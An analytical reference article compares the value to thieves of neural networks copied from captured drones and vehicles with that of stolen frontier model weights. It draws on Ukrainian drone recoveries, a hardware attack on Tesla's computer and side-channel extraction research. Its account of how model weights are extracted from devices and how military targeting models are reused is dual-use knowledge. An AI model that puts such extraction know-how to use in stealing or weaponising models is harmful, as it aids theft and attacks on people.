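# How much captured onboard AI models matter compared with stolen frontier models

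## The two kinds of stolen model and how to compare them

Many cars, delivery robots and drones, and some weapons, carry small neural networks that interpret camera images and help to steer. Anyone who gets hold of such a machine may be able to copy its network. Seizure, salvage, theft and purchase all count here as physical capture. A foreign government might also steal the large general-purpose models that run in data centres and power services such as ChatGPT and Claude. People call both model theft, although the stolen models are very different.

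In both cases, the part worth copying is the model's weights. A neural network turns input numbers into output numbers through a long series of multiplications and additions, and the weights are the learned numbers in that arithmetic. During training, a program runs the network on one example after another, measures how far each output is from the right answer, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. After training, the weights stay fixed. Together with the network's architecture (how many layers it has, of what kind, and in what order), they make up the whole model. They fit in an ordinary file, and a copy works exactly as well as the original. RAND, an American policy research institute, focused its 2024 study of AI security on the weights because they condense all the data, computing, and research that a developer paid for.

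### What each model does

An embedded model runs on a computer inside a vehicle, robot, camera or weapon. Most embedded models do perception or control. A typical example is a detector, which takes in a camera frame and outputs a short list of boxes. A frame of 640 by 640 pixels, with three colour values for each pixel, gives the detector about 1.2 million numbers. Each box has a position and size in the picture, a label such as "pedestrian" or "truck", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. A second program links the boxes that belong to the same object across successive frames into a track, which the machine can use to estimate where the object is heading. A control model takes the tracks, or sometimes the raw picture, and outputs a steering angle or a motor command. The whole cycle repeats many times a second. A user cannot even ask a detector to translate a letter, because it accepts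 only a picture and outputs only boxes.

*A Review of Confidentiality Threats Against Embedded Neural Network Models* (Joud, Moëllic and colleagues, 2021) lists reasons to run a model on the machine itself rather than on a distant server: constant communication drains power, waiting for a reply takes time, and sensitive data would have to cross a network that may be insecure. The onboard hardware ranges from simple microcontrollers to powerful reprogrammable chips. To make the model fit, engineers usually compress it, for example by storing each weight with fewer bits (quantisation). The compressed version may behave a little differently from the developer's original. Someone who copies weights from a captured machine gets the compressed version, which is the right one for studying how the rest of the fleet will behave but probably a worse starting point for further training.

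A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability available at the time. RAND defines it similarly, as a model that matches or exceeds the most advanced ones of its day. A model that was at the frontier in 2024 is therefore no longer there. Frontier models differ from a detector in breadth as well as quality. Mistral Large 4, which the Paris company Mistral introduced in October 2026, is an example of this breadth. Mistral describes a single model that takes in text, images and files, works in more than 160 languages and is strong in finance and manufacturing. The same weights also write software and search source code for security holes. A user can switch the model between these jobs by typing a different request, without retraining it.

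Large 4 is used here as an example of breadth and size, but it is not a frontier model. In blind comparisons that Mistral published, human graders preferred the programming answers of Claude Opus 5.5, a model from the American developer Anthropic, to Large 4's on 78% of the prompts. However, Large 4 is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its weights, so its dimensions are public. Outsiders can mostly only estimate the dimensions of the leading closed models.

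### The difference in size

Engineers call each learned number a parameter, and the space that a model takes up follows from how many parameters it has and how finely each one is stored:

storage in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A model's storage size in bytes is its number of parameters times the bits used for each, divided by 8 because a byte holds eight bits. We assume an onboard detector with 5 million parameters, which is an ordinary size for a small detector, though some machines carry much larger networks. At 16 bits per parameter, it needs 5,000,000 × 16 ÷ 8 = 10 million bytes, or 10 megabytes, about as much as a few phone photos. Mistral says its general-purpose model Large 4 has 1.05 trillion parameters in total, which take up 2.1 terabytes at the same precision.

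| Model | Parameters | At 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small onboard detector (assumed) | 5 million | 10 MB | 5 MB | 2.5 MB |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1.05 trillion | 2.1 TB | 1.05 TB | 525 GB |

At equal precision the ratio is 210,000 to 1. Even the component that Large 4 uses to read images, with 1.6 billion parameters, is 320 times the size of the assumed detector. (Actual files come out slightly larger than the formula gives, because low-precision formats also store scaling factors.)

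Mistral's specification lists only 49 billion "active" parameters for Large 4, because the model sends each piece of text through a small selection of its many sub-networks. This lowers the cost of running the model, but the figure understates how much a thief would have to steal. The selection changes from one piece of text to the next, so a thief needs all the sub-networks.

A model's size affects how easily a thief can copy it and run it. Over a connection of 100 megabits per second, the detector's 10 megabytes transfer in under a second, while the 2.1 terabytes of Large 4 take almost two days. RAND notes that the size of frontier models in general makes unauthorised copying easier to notice or prevent. Running a large model also takes more hardware. Mistral offers Large 4's predecessor, Large 3, which has 675 billion parameters, at 16, 8 and 4 bits. The 8-bit version runs on one server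 of Nvidia's H200 or B200 chips, and the 4-bit version fits on one server of the older H100 or A100 chips. Even when compressed, Large 3 needs data-centre equipment, whereas the detector was already small enough to run on a drone.

### How each model gets lost

Anyone who fields machines has to expect some of them to end up in other hands. Customers resell cars and robots. Drones crash behind enemy lines, and both sides in the war in Ukraine collect them and take them apart. Joud and colleagues therefore assume an attacker who has physical access to the device and time to study it.

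Frontier weights normally stay in guarded data centres. Customers send requests and receive answers through an application programming interface (API), but never receive the weights. A thief therefore has to get past the developer's security, which may not be very strong. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* relays a Financial Times report, which Reuters could not verify, that OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below the third of RAND's five security levels. By 2024, RAND had counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked permanently.

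Capturing a device does not by itself give the attacker the model. Joud and colleagues consider it most realistic that the attacker starts with a black box. The attacker can feed pictures to the device, record the output, which may be only a label or a full set of scores, and measure the device's power use or electromagnetic emissions while it computes. Learning the weights and architecture takes a further step.

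Security researchers use the same image to sort attacks on models, where an attack usually means an input designed to make the model err. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the model's internals. They try an input, look at the answer and try another, or work on a different model in the hope that both make the same mistakes. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows all the weights and the structure. They can calculate how a small change to each pixel of a picture would move the model's score, and can do this on a private computer without querying the target again. Joud and colleagues list moving from black box to white box as one of the goals of extracting a model, alongside stealing intellectual property and the model's performance.

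They also adopt the distinction between fidelity and accuracy, which affects what a thief needs to recover. Fidelity measures how closely a copy reproduces the original's answers, including the wrong ones, while accuracy measures how well the copy does the job. A competitor who wants a good pedestrian detector cares about accuracy and would gladly correct the original's errors. Someone who wants to evade machines running the original cares about fidelity, because they can exploit the errors the copy reproduces.

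### Four questions for the comparison

A thief who copies a model's weights avoids the cost of training it. RAND cites training costs of 78 million dollars for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly 200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both from 2023. These figures are a weak guide to what the thief can now do that they couldn't do before, and by that standard either a captured onboard model or a stolen frontier model could matter more. The comparison therefore uses four questions, which are this reference's own way of organizing the evidence and not an established measure.

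1. How large is the counterfactual gain?
2. How many actors could use the model?
3. How long does the gain last?
4. Can the owner repair the loss?

The counterfactual gain is what a thief can do with the stolen model beyond what the best available substitute would allow. The substitute might be an open-weight model, a commercial product, a model the thief trains from scratch or, if the thief wants to defeat the machine, a black-box attack. The gain therefore depends on the thief as well as the model. An army with its own drone programme has better substitutes than a militia without one, so the same detector may be worth more to the militia, if the militia can use it.

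The second question addresses that proviso. Hardware limits how many people could use a very large model. For a small detector, the number depends more on who else has the right camera, has a machine to put the model in and wants to find the same objects. Copying complicates the count because the first thief can pass the file on without losing anything.

A stolen model keeps its abilities, but it becomes outdated as substitutes and the owner's own models improve. Mistral trained Large 4 for three more weeks between its preview in early October 2026 and the release of its weights later that month. This raised its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of software work through a command line, from 28% to 41%. Someone who had stolen the preview version would have held an outdated model within the month. For some purposes, such as a crime that the older model can already support, only the model's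 absolute abilities matter, and those would not have changed.

The two kinds of stolen model also differ in how well the owner can limit the damage after a theft. No owner can recall a copied file, but the maker of a fleet of robots can retrain the detector and send every robot the new version, after which an attack built on the old weights may stop working. The developer of a frontier model has no comparable remedy against someone who runs the stolen copy as a general tool. It can close an abusive customer's account, but RAND points out that a thief with the weights can use the model without restrictions or monitoring.

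The first question comes first because the other three hardly matter when the gain is close to zero. Suppose a company spends three years and 30 million euros on a detector for its delivery robots, and the detector finds 94 of every 100 pedestrians in tests. A rival buys one of the robots second-hand and hires a specialist, who takes two months to recover the weights. Anyone can download an open-weight detector that finds 93 of 100 in the same tests after an ordinary engineer spends two weeks adjusting it. The rival has therefore spent about six extra weeks to find one more pedestrian in a hundred. The owner would record the loss of a 30-million-euro asset, but the counterfactual gain is close to zero, and would remain so even if a thousand other firms got the file.

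Large 4 is a real case of the same kind. Its original training occupied 4,000 Nvidia processors for roughly two months, or nearly 6 million processor-hours if they ran throughout (Franzen, 2026, *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model*). By 29 October, the weights were on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). A burglar who stole them from Mistral's data centre the next day would have had what everyone else could download. The same burglary on the day of the preview would have given the thief a lead of about three weeks. RAND concludes that once a model is public, securing particular copies of it no longer has any value.

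The comparison for the delivery robot changes if the buyer wants to rob the robots and needs a way to approach without being detected as a pedestrian. The free detector is then a poor substitute for the company's own model, because the two may fail on different pictures. This buyer has to compare an attack designed with the recovered weights with the best attack possible without them. The difference has to be measured by experiment, and it doesn't depend on the 30 million euros or the one pedestrian in a hundred.

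## What has been recovered from captured machines

Anyone who wants to exploit a particular detector's errors must first extract that detector from the machine. As of October 2026, no public source confirms that anybody has copied the weights from a captured weapon and reused them. The most extensive publicly reported recovery involved Russian drones that attacked the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. Ukrainian officials say their experts read the files on an onboard computer, including code that showed which kinds of target the drone would attack. Most other accounts describe only the hardware.

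The finds are easier to compare when sorted by how far the new owner got.

| Depth of recovery | What the new owner has | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Parts identified | Makes and models of the computer, camera and radios | Tracing suppliers, estimating what the machine could run |
| Stored files read | Maps, flight logs, settings, program code | Learning routes, launch sites and target types |
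| Software running | The machine's own programs, working on a bench | Showing it pictures and recording its answers |
| Weights copied | The trained network as a file | Calculating its response to any picture, running it elsewhere |
| Model reused or attacked | A working copy in another machine, or an attack designed with it | A practical advantage over the original owner or a competitor |

The steps don't have to happen in this order. Someone can copy a weights file from a drive without starting the machine, or start the machine and test it for weeks without finding the file.

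### Parts

Ukraine's military intelligence agency lists components from captured Russian weapons on its public website, War&Sanctions. In June 2025 it described the V2U, a propeller drone that Russia launches from a catapult with a warhead of about three kilograms. The agency says the V2U searches for and selects targets by itself. Hubina (2025), in *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*, quotes the agency's description of the computer, a Chinese Leetop A203 built around Nvidia's Jetson Orin. The Jetson Orin is a small module for running neural networks inside robots and cameras, and its cheapest variants cost 249 dollars. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* gives the Leetop board as the A603, as do later accounts. The discrepancy matters little because all these accounts agree on the Nvidia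 module, which does the computing.

The V2U also carried a good camera, a laser rangefinder pointing at the ground, a satellite receiver, a 128-gigabyte drive, and a mobile-phone router with a SIM card from a Ukrainian provider. From the camera and the drive, the agency inferred that the drone may navigate by comparing camera images with stored pictures of the terrain. The parts are much weaker evidence about the detector. A 10-megabyte network like the one assumed earlier would fill less than a ten-thousandth of the drive, and it would take up the same space whether or not it worked well.

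Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* says that the drone's camera and Jetson computer together make machine vision possible, and that it could find and attack Ukrainian forces on its own if its developers trained the models well. Ukrainian intelligence also found a Jetson in an upgraded Shahed, the long-range attack drone that Russia sends against Ukrainian cities. According to United24 Media's *Russia deploys upgraded Shahed drones with Nvidia AI and Western tech*, experts believe the computer enables target recognition. In both cases, the drone's abilities are a reasonable guess based on confirmed hardware.

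*How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026), a study for the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that V2U drones intercepted in June and July 2025 had modems for the mobile-phone network. Those intercepted in October and November had no modem or other link to the outside. Without a link, an operator cannot choose a target during flight, so either the onboard software or whoever programmed the route must choose it.

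The Molniya, a cheap drone made of foam and plywood, followed the same path. Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s in September 2025 alone. TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian 'Molniya' drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin* describes a Molniya that struck a Ukrainian facility in the summer of 2026 with no visible control antenna. Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises Ukraine's defence minister, said it had only a camera and a computer, an arrangement he had previously seen only in the V2U. TechRadar noted that no independent laboratory had confirmed which chip was inside.

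Taking a machine apart can also disprove a claim about its AI. The Russian company Kronshtadt advertised AI features for its large Orion drone, but Ukrainian specialists who examined downed Orions found none of the advanced onboard computing that such features would normally need. This is evidence that the Orion lacks that hardware, because the specialists looked where it would have to be. Bondar concludes that the Orion is a conventionally piloted aircraft with some automated assistance.

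The recovered parts can also help governments tighten export controls. Bondar counted 705 components relevant to AI in Ukraine's database of recovered Russian equipment. American companies accounted for 57% of the processors and 69% of the memory hardware. Governments can act on those figures without reading any files from the machines, which helps to explain why Ukraine publishes so much about circuit boards.

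### Stored files

Investigators have read files from crashed drones for years, usually to find the people behind them. *Drone Forensics*, published by JAPCC, a NATO-accredited centre for air power, lists launch locations, flight profiles and logistical links among the things such data can reveal. A log showing where a drone took off may be more useful to an artillery unit than any neural network on board.

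The files from Zaporizhzhia show more about the model itself. On 6 July 2026, a group of about six Molniyas flew towards a petrol station in the city. One hit the wall of an apartment building and exploded, killing three people. The New York Times investigated the attack, and the fullest summary of its report is *NYT* (2026), published by Meduza, an independent Russian news outlet. Ukrainian officials told the newspaper that the Nvidia module in the drone was not encrypted. Experts could therefore examine the terrain images the drone used to stay on course and code that showed what it had been trained to recognise and attack.

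Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* adds that modules from intact test drones were also unencrypted. The Insider, an investigative outlet, also reports the terrain images and target categories. However, all three outlets relay the New York Times on the modules' contents, so they count as one source. The Times relies on Ukrainian officials and investigators.

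The evidence for the hardware is stronger. Officials showed the reporters the wreckage of two AI-equipped drones, and Nvidia confirmed from the reporters' photographs that the module in each was a Jetson Orin. This closed the gap TechRadar had pointed out, at least for those two drones. According to Meduza, the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians does not appear in the article.

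Someone can learn a drone's target types from a list in its program, without analyzing its weights. A detector typically outputs a class as a number, and the list translates that number into a name, such as "propane tank" for class 3. The list doesn't show how often the drone detects its targets or whether it would recognize a propane tank under a tarpaulin, because those depend on the weights.

The investigators could probably still have recovered the weights. A drone without a radio link has to carry its whole network. If they could read images and code from the module's storage, they could very likely read the weights file too, unless the crash had damaged it or the developers had protected it separately. Developers often convert a network into a form tuned to one type of chip, which would make the file awkward to use on other hardware, but investigators could buy an identical Jetson for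 a few hundred dollars. None of the three outlets mentions a copy of the weights, so this is an inference from how such drones work.

The code would also show how far the Molniya had changed. In April 2026 Bondar described the mass-produced version as having a much simpler aid. The operator locks onto a target, and if the radio link fails, the software follows a contrasting, moving shape without classifying it. The summer drones, by contrast, reportedly carried a list of categories. Anyone who had taken apart an older Molniya and assumed the new one worked the same way would have prepared for the wrong system.

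Bondar refers to an analysis of software recovered from the V2U, so someone has read at least part of the program. The analysis suggests that the drone's developers are working on further versions, including one for carrying cargo. Bondar also writes that the drone reportedly runs a trained YOLOv5, a detector whose design and software are public, and that it recognises objects by contrast, shape and motion "rather than semantic classification". These claims are hard to reconcile, because YOLOv5 normally gives each object a class. A list of the network's outputs would settle the matter, but Bondar doesn't give one.

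Some information about onboard software is available without capturing a drone. An operator of the Lancet, another Russian attack drone, told an interviewer about an AI aid called "Ira" that takes over in the final approach. Bondar traced the name to IRRA, which the manufacturer ZALA Aero advertises for inspecting energy infrastructure and spotting fires. She infers that the military and civilian drones share the same software architecture. If she is right, part of what analysts could learn from a captured Lancet was already in ZALA's marketing. Estimates of how much a capture adds should exclude such public information.

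### Software that still runs

Investigators can learn things from a working system that they cannot learn from parts and file names. In May 2025, according to Beskrestnov, seven V2Us circled over the village of Velykyi Burluk and then dived at vehicles and people near a parcel depot and a market. Each had differently coloured wings, and he thinks the drones used the colours to recognise one another. Long War Journal points out that drones with modems could also have coordinated by radio. Bondar considers the visual explanation consistent with what people observed but unconfirmed. A technician could test it by running the software on a bench and checking whether it reacts to pictures of painted wings. None of the accounts of the V2U describes such a test.

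In the best-known civilian case, researchers did gain access to a running system. In December 2023, Christian Werling, Niclas Kühnapfel and Hans Niklas Jacob of the Technical University of Berlin presented an attack on Tesla's Autopilot computer at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hackers' conference in Hamburg. They briefly disturbed the computer's power supply, which made it skip a security check and gave them full administrator rights. They could then read program code, user data and a secret key that identifies the individual computer to Tesla's servers. The data included a video with location information that an earlier owner had deleted.

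These administrator rights should also give access to the driving networks, because the computer has to load them to use them. In the published summary of their talk, though, the researchers claim to have obtained code, user data and keys, and don't claim to have copied a network or run one elsewhere. They also had an undamaged computer, a stable power supply and as much time as they wanted, which an army rarely has. The case shows that a determined group can break a serious manufacturer's protection on a device it owns, but not how often that would work on a wreck.

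### The Hornet

The Hornet is the main case of Russia capturing a Western-designed drone. Ukraine has used it since the spring of 2025 against trucks and other vehicles far behind Russian lines. It comes from a group of companies linked to Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. It flies a route with little help from an operator, identifies possible targets and shows them on the operator's screen. It can also complete its dive after losing the radio link. These functions require a trained vision system on board.

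Euromaidan Press' *Russia captures Hornet AI drone that Ukraine uses to cut logistics* reports that Russian forces captured a Hornet and took it apart, but did not get the software that makes it work. The article cites Defense Express, a Ukrainian defence outlet. Both outlets have an interest in reassuring readers that the loss was harmless, and Euromaidan Press gives no technical reason for the claim. Some of the software must have been aboard when the drone took off. It might have been erased, encrypted or destroyed in the crash, or Russian engineers might not have read it by the time of the report. These possibilities have very different consequences for Ukraine, since Russian engineers could keep trying to decrypt an encrypted drive.

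The main available source on Russian findings is *American Hornet* (Shumlianskyi, 2026), an article for the Ukrainian military outlet Militarnyi that draws on Russian analyses of debris. By May 2026, the Russians had collected many remains, identified the motor, battery cells and satellite antenna, and listed the radio bands. They also noticed that the antenna had no added shielding, which suggests that satellite navigation may be only a backup or a way to detect jamming. They reported a programmable self-destruction mode, but Shumlianskyi doesn't say whether it destroys data, the whole aircraft or both.

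The article describes the vision system only from outside observation. The Hornet locks on from about 300 to 500 metres and sometimes misses because its automatic dive ignores small obstacles. In some attacks it switched from a vehicle to infantry, so Shumlianskyi concludes that mobile fire teams may be on its list of priority targets. The Ukrainian experts in Zaporizhzhia say they found the target types in the code, whereas what has been published about the Hornet's targets comes from watching it attack, which fits the claim that Russia never read the software.

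This is weak support, however, because Shumlianskyi limited himself to material the Russians had already published, so that his article would not help them. A Russian laboratory that had copied the Hornet's network would have good reason not to reveal this in the channels he was reading. He and Euromaidan Press leave open what became of the weights, and the evidence that the weights are safe is no better than an unexplained statement from an interested party.

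### Why possession may not be enough

A manufacturer can encrypt the stored weights and keep the key in a chip that releases it only to approved software, so copying the drive yields nothing usable. But no drone computer can run a detector on encrypted weights fast enough to steer by, so once the machine starts, the weights have to be decrypted somewhere inside it. An intruder who takes control of the running system, as the Berlin researchers did with Tesla's computer, may be able to reach them there.

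Crashes and explosions destroy storage chips, and a sudden loss of power can corrupt the index that records where each file begins. Losing part of a file does more damage to a neural network than to a map. The surviving half of a terrain image is still usable, but every camera frame has to pass through all of a network's layers, so losing one layer can make the rest useless.

A machine can also erase its own data. If the storage is encrypted, destroying a key of a few dozen bytes makes the rest unreadable. The machine has to detect that it is lost and still have power, so a drone that breaks its battery connector on landing may be unable to erase the key.

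Large numbers help the collector against damage. All drones with the same software version normally carry the same weights, so one good copy is enough. If each lost drone has a probability p of coming down with readable storage, the chance of getting at least one good copy from n drones is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Beskrestnov estimated in May 2025 that Russia was using 30 to 50 V2Us a day. At 30 a day, Ukraine would face 900 in a month. If only one in 200 fell into Ukrainian hands with readable storage, the chance of recovering at least one readable copy in that month would be 1 − 0.995⁹⁰⁰, or about 99%. The one-in-200 rate is invented, but even a much lower rate would only delay the first readable copy by a few months.

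Encryption, by contrast, either holds or fails for the whole fleet. If every drone has the same sound protection, capturing more wrecks doesn't make them easier to read, except that engineers with a large supply can try methods that might destroy the device. For a weapon that an army expects to lose in large numbers, encryption therefore matters far more than the chance that a crash will destroy the drive. The Russian developers apparently left it out, if the account from Zaporizhzhia is right.

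When researchers can't access the stored file, they have tried to recover networks through side channels, such as the power use and electromagnetic emissions that the attacker in Joud and colleagues' review measures. A chip's power use varies slightly with the numbers it is multiplying. If the researcher knows the input, the secret weight is the main unknown, and the researcher can estimate it by statistically testing which value best fits many repeated measurements.

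*CSI NN* (Batina, Bhasin and colleagues, 2019) recovered both the structure and the weights of small networks on simple microcontrollers from their electromagnetic emissions. Later work on faster chips has often recovered less. *TPUXtract* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2024) recovered the layers and settings of networks running on a commercial Google accelerator with very high accuracy, but not the weights. Someone who knows the structure can train a similar network, although it may not make the same errors.

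A Jetson performs many multiplications at once, which makes the signal from any single weight hard to isolate. A detector with 5 million weights also has far more unknowns to recover than a 128- or 256-bit cipher key, the traditional target of side-channel measurements. Side channels therefore look like a realistic threat to small devices in a laboratory but a laborious way to extract a model from a modern drone, and they are unnecessary if the storage is unencrypted.

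### What the lack of public evidence means

Armies have reason to publicize the hardware they find in captured weapons and to keep quiet about any models they copy. When Ukraine publishes a photograph of an American chip in a Russian missile, it puts pressure on exporters and loses almost nothing. If it announced that it had copied the missile's detection network, Russia could retrain the network and encrypt the next version. The public record would therefore contain many reports of parts and few of model weights, even if both sides were copying every network they could get.

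The lack of public reports is only weak evidence that Ukraine has not copied the weights of a Russian drone. Suppose an observer starts with even odds that it has, and thinks there is a 10% chance that the public would have heard of it. Hearing nothing then lowers the probability only to 0.5 × 0.9 ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5), or 47%. If the question is whether Ukraine has found a certain chip in a certain missile, and such finds become public 90% of the time, hearing nothing lowers the probability from 50% to 9%. The percentages are assumptions, but any reasonable choice would leave a gap between the two results.

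It is more likely than not that specialists recovered the network from the summer Molniyas, because officials described storage that anyone could read, from several drones, some nearly intact. It would be odd for specialists to study the code without also copying the network. For the Hornet, the public evidence hardly supports an estimate either way.

The visible defences in Zaporizhzhia don't establish whether anyone has used a copied network. The city has put up roughly 240 miles of netting, and Tom's Hardware reports plastic sheets propped at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition. Engineers might have tested those angles on a copy of the Russian detector, but they might equally have heard that the drones look for propane tanks and tried to disguise the tanks.

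## Running a recovered model in one's own machines

If Ukrainian specialists did copy the detector from one of the Zaporizhzhia drones, Ukraine could try to use it in a drone of its own. The detector only draws boxes around objects in an image, so Ukraine would have to supply the parts that take the picture, follow the boxes from frame to frame and steer the drone. The detector would be useful only if it recognizes objects that Ukraine wants to find.

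### What the network needs around it

The computer is usually the easiest part to replace, because the new owner can buy the same type of chip. According to Mint's *Is Russia using Nvidia minicomputers to power AI drones*, Nvidia describes the Jetson modules found in the Russian drones as consumer-grade products for students, developers and start-ups. The weights also need inference software, which carries out the network's arithmetic on the chip.

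The picture is harder to match. Before a frame reaches the network, another program shrinks it, puts the colours in a fixed order and rescales the brightness. If the new owner gets one of these steps wrong, the software keeps running but the detections get worse, and the cause can be hard to find. The lens matters too, because it determines how large an object appears:

width of view = 2 × distance × tan(viewing angle ÷ 2)

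At 500 metres, a lens with a 60-degree viewing angle covers a strip 577 metres wide. In a frame 640 pixels wide, a 7-metre truck spans about 8 pixels. Through a 20-degree lens, the same truck spans about 25 pixels. A network trained to recognise trucks in images from one lens may miss them in images from the other.

Ukraine ran into this problem with its own models. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 study based on dozens of interviews, describes Avengers, a volunteer team that later joined the Ministry of Defence. In 2022 the team trained models to follow Russian columns in footage from fixed cameras along main roads. After the Russian retreat from northern Ukraine, few columns passed those cameras, and the team had to work with drone footage, in which the angles, resolutions and object sizes were different. It ended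 up with several small models, each for footage from particular drones, because they were much more accurate than a single large one. Drone makers can now ask the ministry for training footage that matches their product's altitude, camera and resolution. If models transfer this poorly within one army, a captor should expect at least as much trouble using a recovered model in its own machines.

The software then has to turn the boxes into flight commands. In a module from The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, one algorithm follows the target and another manages the flight, while a separate neural network refines the target's outline. Fitting such a system to a new aircraft takes manual work. CSIS reports that integrating a similar kit, ZIR, takes several weeks to a month. A captor would also have to work out what each part of the software sends to the next, which ZIR's engineers already know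 because they wrote it.

The captor can avoid most of this by moving the entire module, often no bigger than a bar of soap, so that the camera, processor and software stay together. However, each captured module equips only one machine, while a copied file could equip thousands. The maker can also lock the module. For example, VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian targeting system, requires a PIN before each mission.

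All this would probably take a state or a company with competent engineers weeks or months of extra work, and an armed group might never finish it. Whether the work is worthwhile depends on what the detector was trained to find.

### Whose vehicles it recognises

Developers train a weapon's detector to find their enemy's equipment, and the army that captures the weapon is usually that enemy. If Russia copied the network from the Hornet, it would have a detector trained to find Russian vehicles. Detectors recognise what their training pictures showed and do worse on everything else, so this mismatch should make a captured model less valuable, but no published test measures by how much.

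The Lancet is probably a good example. Bondar infers from reports of its upgrades that the manufacturer has trained its model on Ukrainian equipment and a broad range of Western-made equipment. A copy run by a Ukrainian unit would be good at finding Ukraine's own armour. The unit could retrain the copy with pictures of Russian vehicles, but it would need the same pictures to retrain a free detector.

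The argument has limits. Both armies still use tanks and infantry vehicles of Soviet design, so a detector trained to recognise a T-72 will detect one on either side, without distinguishing whose it is. Many other targets are not military equipment and are found in both countries. Mint, citing the New York Times, reports that Ukrainian investigators said the drones tested over Zaporizhzhia had apparently learned to recognise petrol stations. ZIR's list of targets includes infantry, civilian cars, minivans and trucks.

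A detector that separates friend from enemy may also have learned features of both. The Insider's *Anthropic says it disrupted a Russia-based operation* (2026) describes a small Russian team that trained a classifier on combat footage from Ukraine and put Russian systems on its "friendly" list. If Ukrainian forces captured such a model, they would want the same distinction with the labels swapped.

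These exceptions help the captor less than they seem to, because people, cars and trucks are also the easiest things to detect without a captured model. The standard public version of YOLOv5, the detector that the V2U reportedly runs, already recognises all three. The mismatch is worst for detectors that recognise particular models of tank or artillery, which are much harder to replace with free ones.

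### The free alternative

An engineer who needs a detector can download an open-weight one and train it further on a modest number of labelled pictures (fine-tuning). In 2025 CSIS found that Ukrainian companies were increasingly building on open-source vision software and existing models. This approach was fast and cheap, and a drone that will probably be destroyed on its first flight doesn't justify much custom work. The makers of ZIR trained their model on openly available data. The Fourth Law's module, including its camera and small computer, cost about $50 to $100.

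*The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (June 2025), from the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group that follows the war, likewise traced Ukraine's drone AI to commercial, open-source and other available technology. But its source was an expert at the Wadhwani AI Center, the part of CSIS that produced the other study, so the agreement between the two reports is weaker evidence than it looks. The expert added that these technologies were reaching their "glass ceilings". If so, a captured model that performed better would have had some value.

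The institute found little sign that anyone had such a model. In early June 2025, neither side was using AI drones at scale. A Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested machine vision for almost two years called it "raw" and said that the cameras on small attack drones could not recognise targets at 500 metres. Footage from January 2024 showed a Lancet locking onto an armoured vehicle and then hitting a pile of debris. Both armies had meanwhile turned to drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which jamming cannot affect. In 2025, these were often the best alternative to a stolen model for an army that wanted to get its drones past jammers.

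By 2026 the finding about scale was out of date, at least for simple aids. In April Bondar reported that every mass-produced version of the Molniya had its homing aid. In October NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) reported that dozens of Ukrainian units were using The Fourth Law's Lupynis-10-TFL-1, whose onboard computer takes over for the last 500 metres. Drones that choose their own targets seem to be rarer, although Russia has flown the V2U since 2025 and tested the AI-equipped Molniyas between May and July 2026.

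The finding about open-source models has held up better. The V2U reportedly uses YOLOv5, and Bondar describes a national strategy of adapting algorithms and models from abroad instead of competing at the frontier. Dubow (2026) similarly writes in *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone* that Russia lags behind in frontier models but has invested heavily in narrow military uses. Russia was able to build these weapons without a leading AI industry, and apparently without needing to capture anyone else's models.

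The Russian team with the "friendly" list shows how few people it may take to build a substitute for a recovered model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) documents the case because the team wrote much of its software with Claude. They were a small group of freelancers who also took civilian contracts. They began in mid-May 2026, and the report covers activity up to August, so they had at most three and a half months to produce their classifier, a terminal guidance system and software for coordinating a swarm. Tom's Hardware's *Russian freelancers use Claude to program autonomous combat drone swarm* reports that they tested the software on development boards and that it is unclear whether it ever flew. Their classifier may have been poor, but they trained it themselves, and none of the reports mentions a captured drone.

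### What a copied detector still saves

Training images are harder to get than the software. When the Avengers team started, no commercial product could classify Russian equipment in drone footage, and volunteers and private companies had to help label the images. CNA's *Russian team ‘misused’ Claude AI to train a killer drone* (2026) notes that Anthropic doesn't say where the freelancers got their footage, which could have come from Telegram channels or public archives of the war. Better-funded developers want far more footage. Hale (2026), in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*, reports that Enabled Intelligence will train drone models on 500,000 hours of recordings from Ukraine.

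A captured detector provides some of the benefit of a collection of battlefield recordings, without the recordings themselves. Russia and Ukraine gain little from this because they film the war every day, but a country that isn't fighting gains more. CSIS warns that countries without battlefield data must plan well ahead to build datasets on enemy equipment. A state that expects to face Western-made tanks could use the Lancet's detector to detect them, as its developers intended. An army that captures a detector may therefore have less use for it than an ally it shares the file with.

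That benefit would fade. Ukrainian engineers frequently retrain their models because Russia changes its decoys and camouflage. The Kyiv Independent's *Inside the institution where Ukraine races to counter Russia's evolving drones* (2026) quotes government researchers who estimate that Russia can modify its drones every two or three months. Both armies have built ways to keep their models current. Kronshtadt, which makes Russia's Orion drone, offers a system called Mushtra-E that collects new images from the user's own drones, retrains the networks and returns them to service. A captor gets the model from one round of retraining, but not the means to produce the next one.

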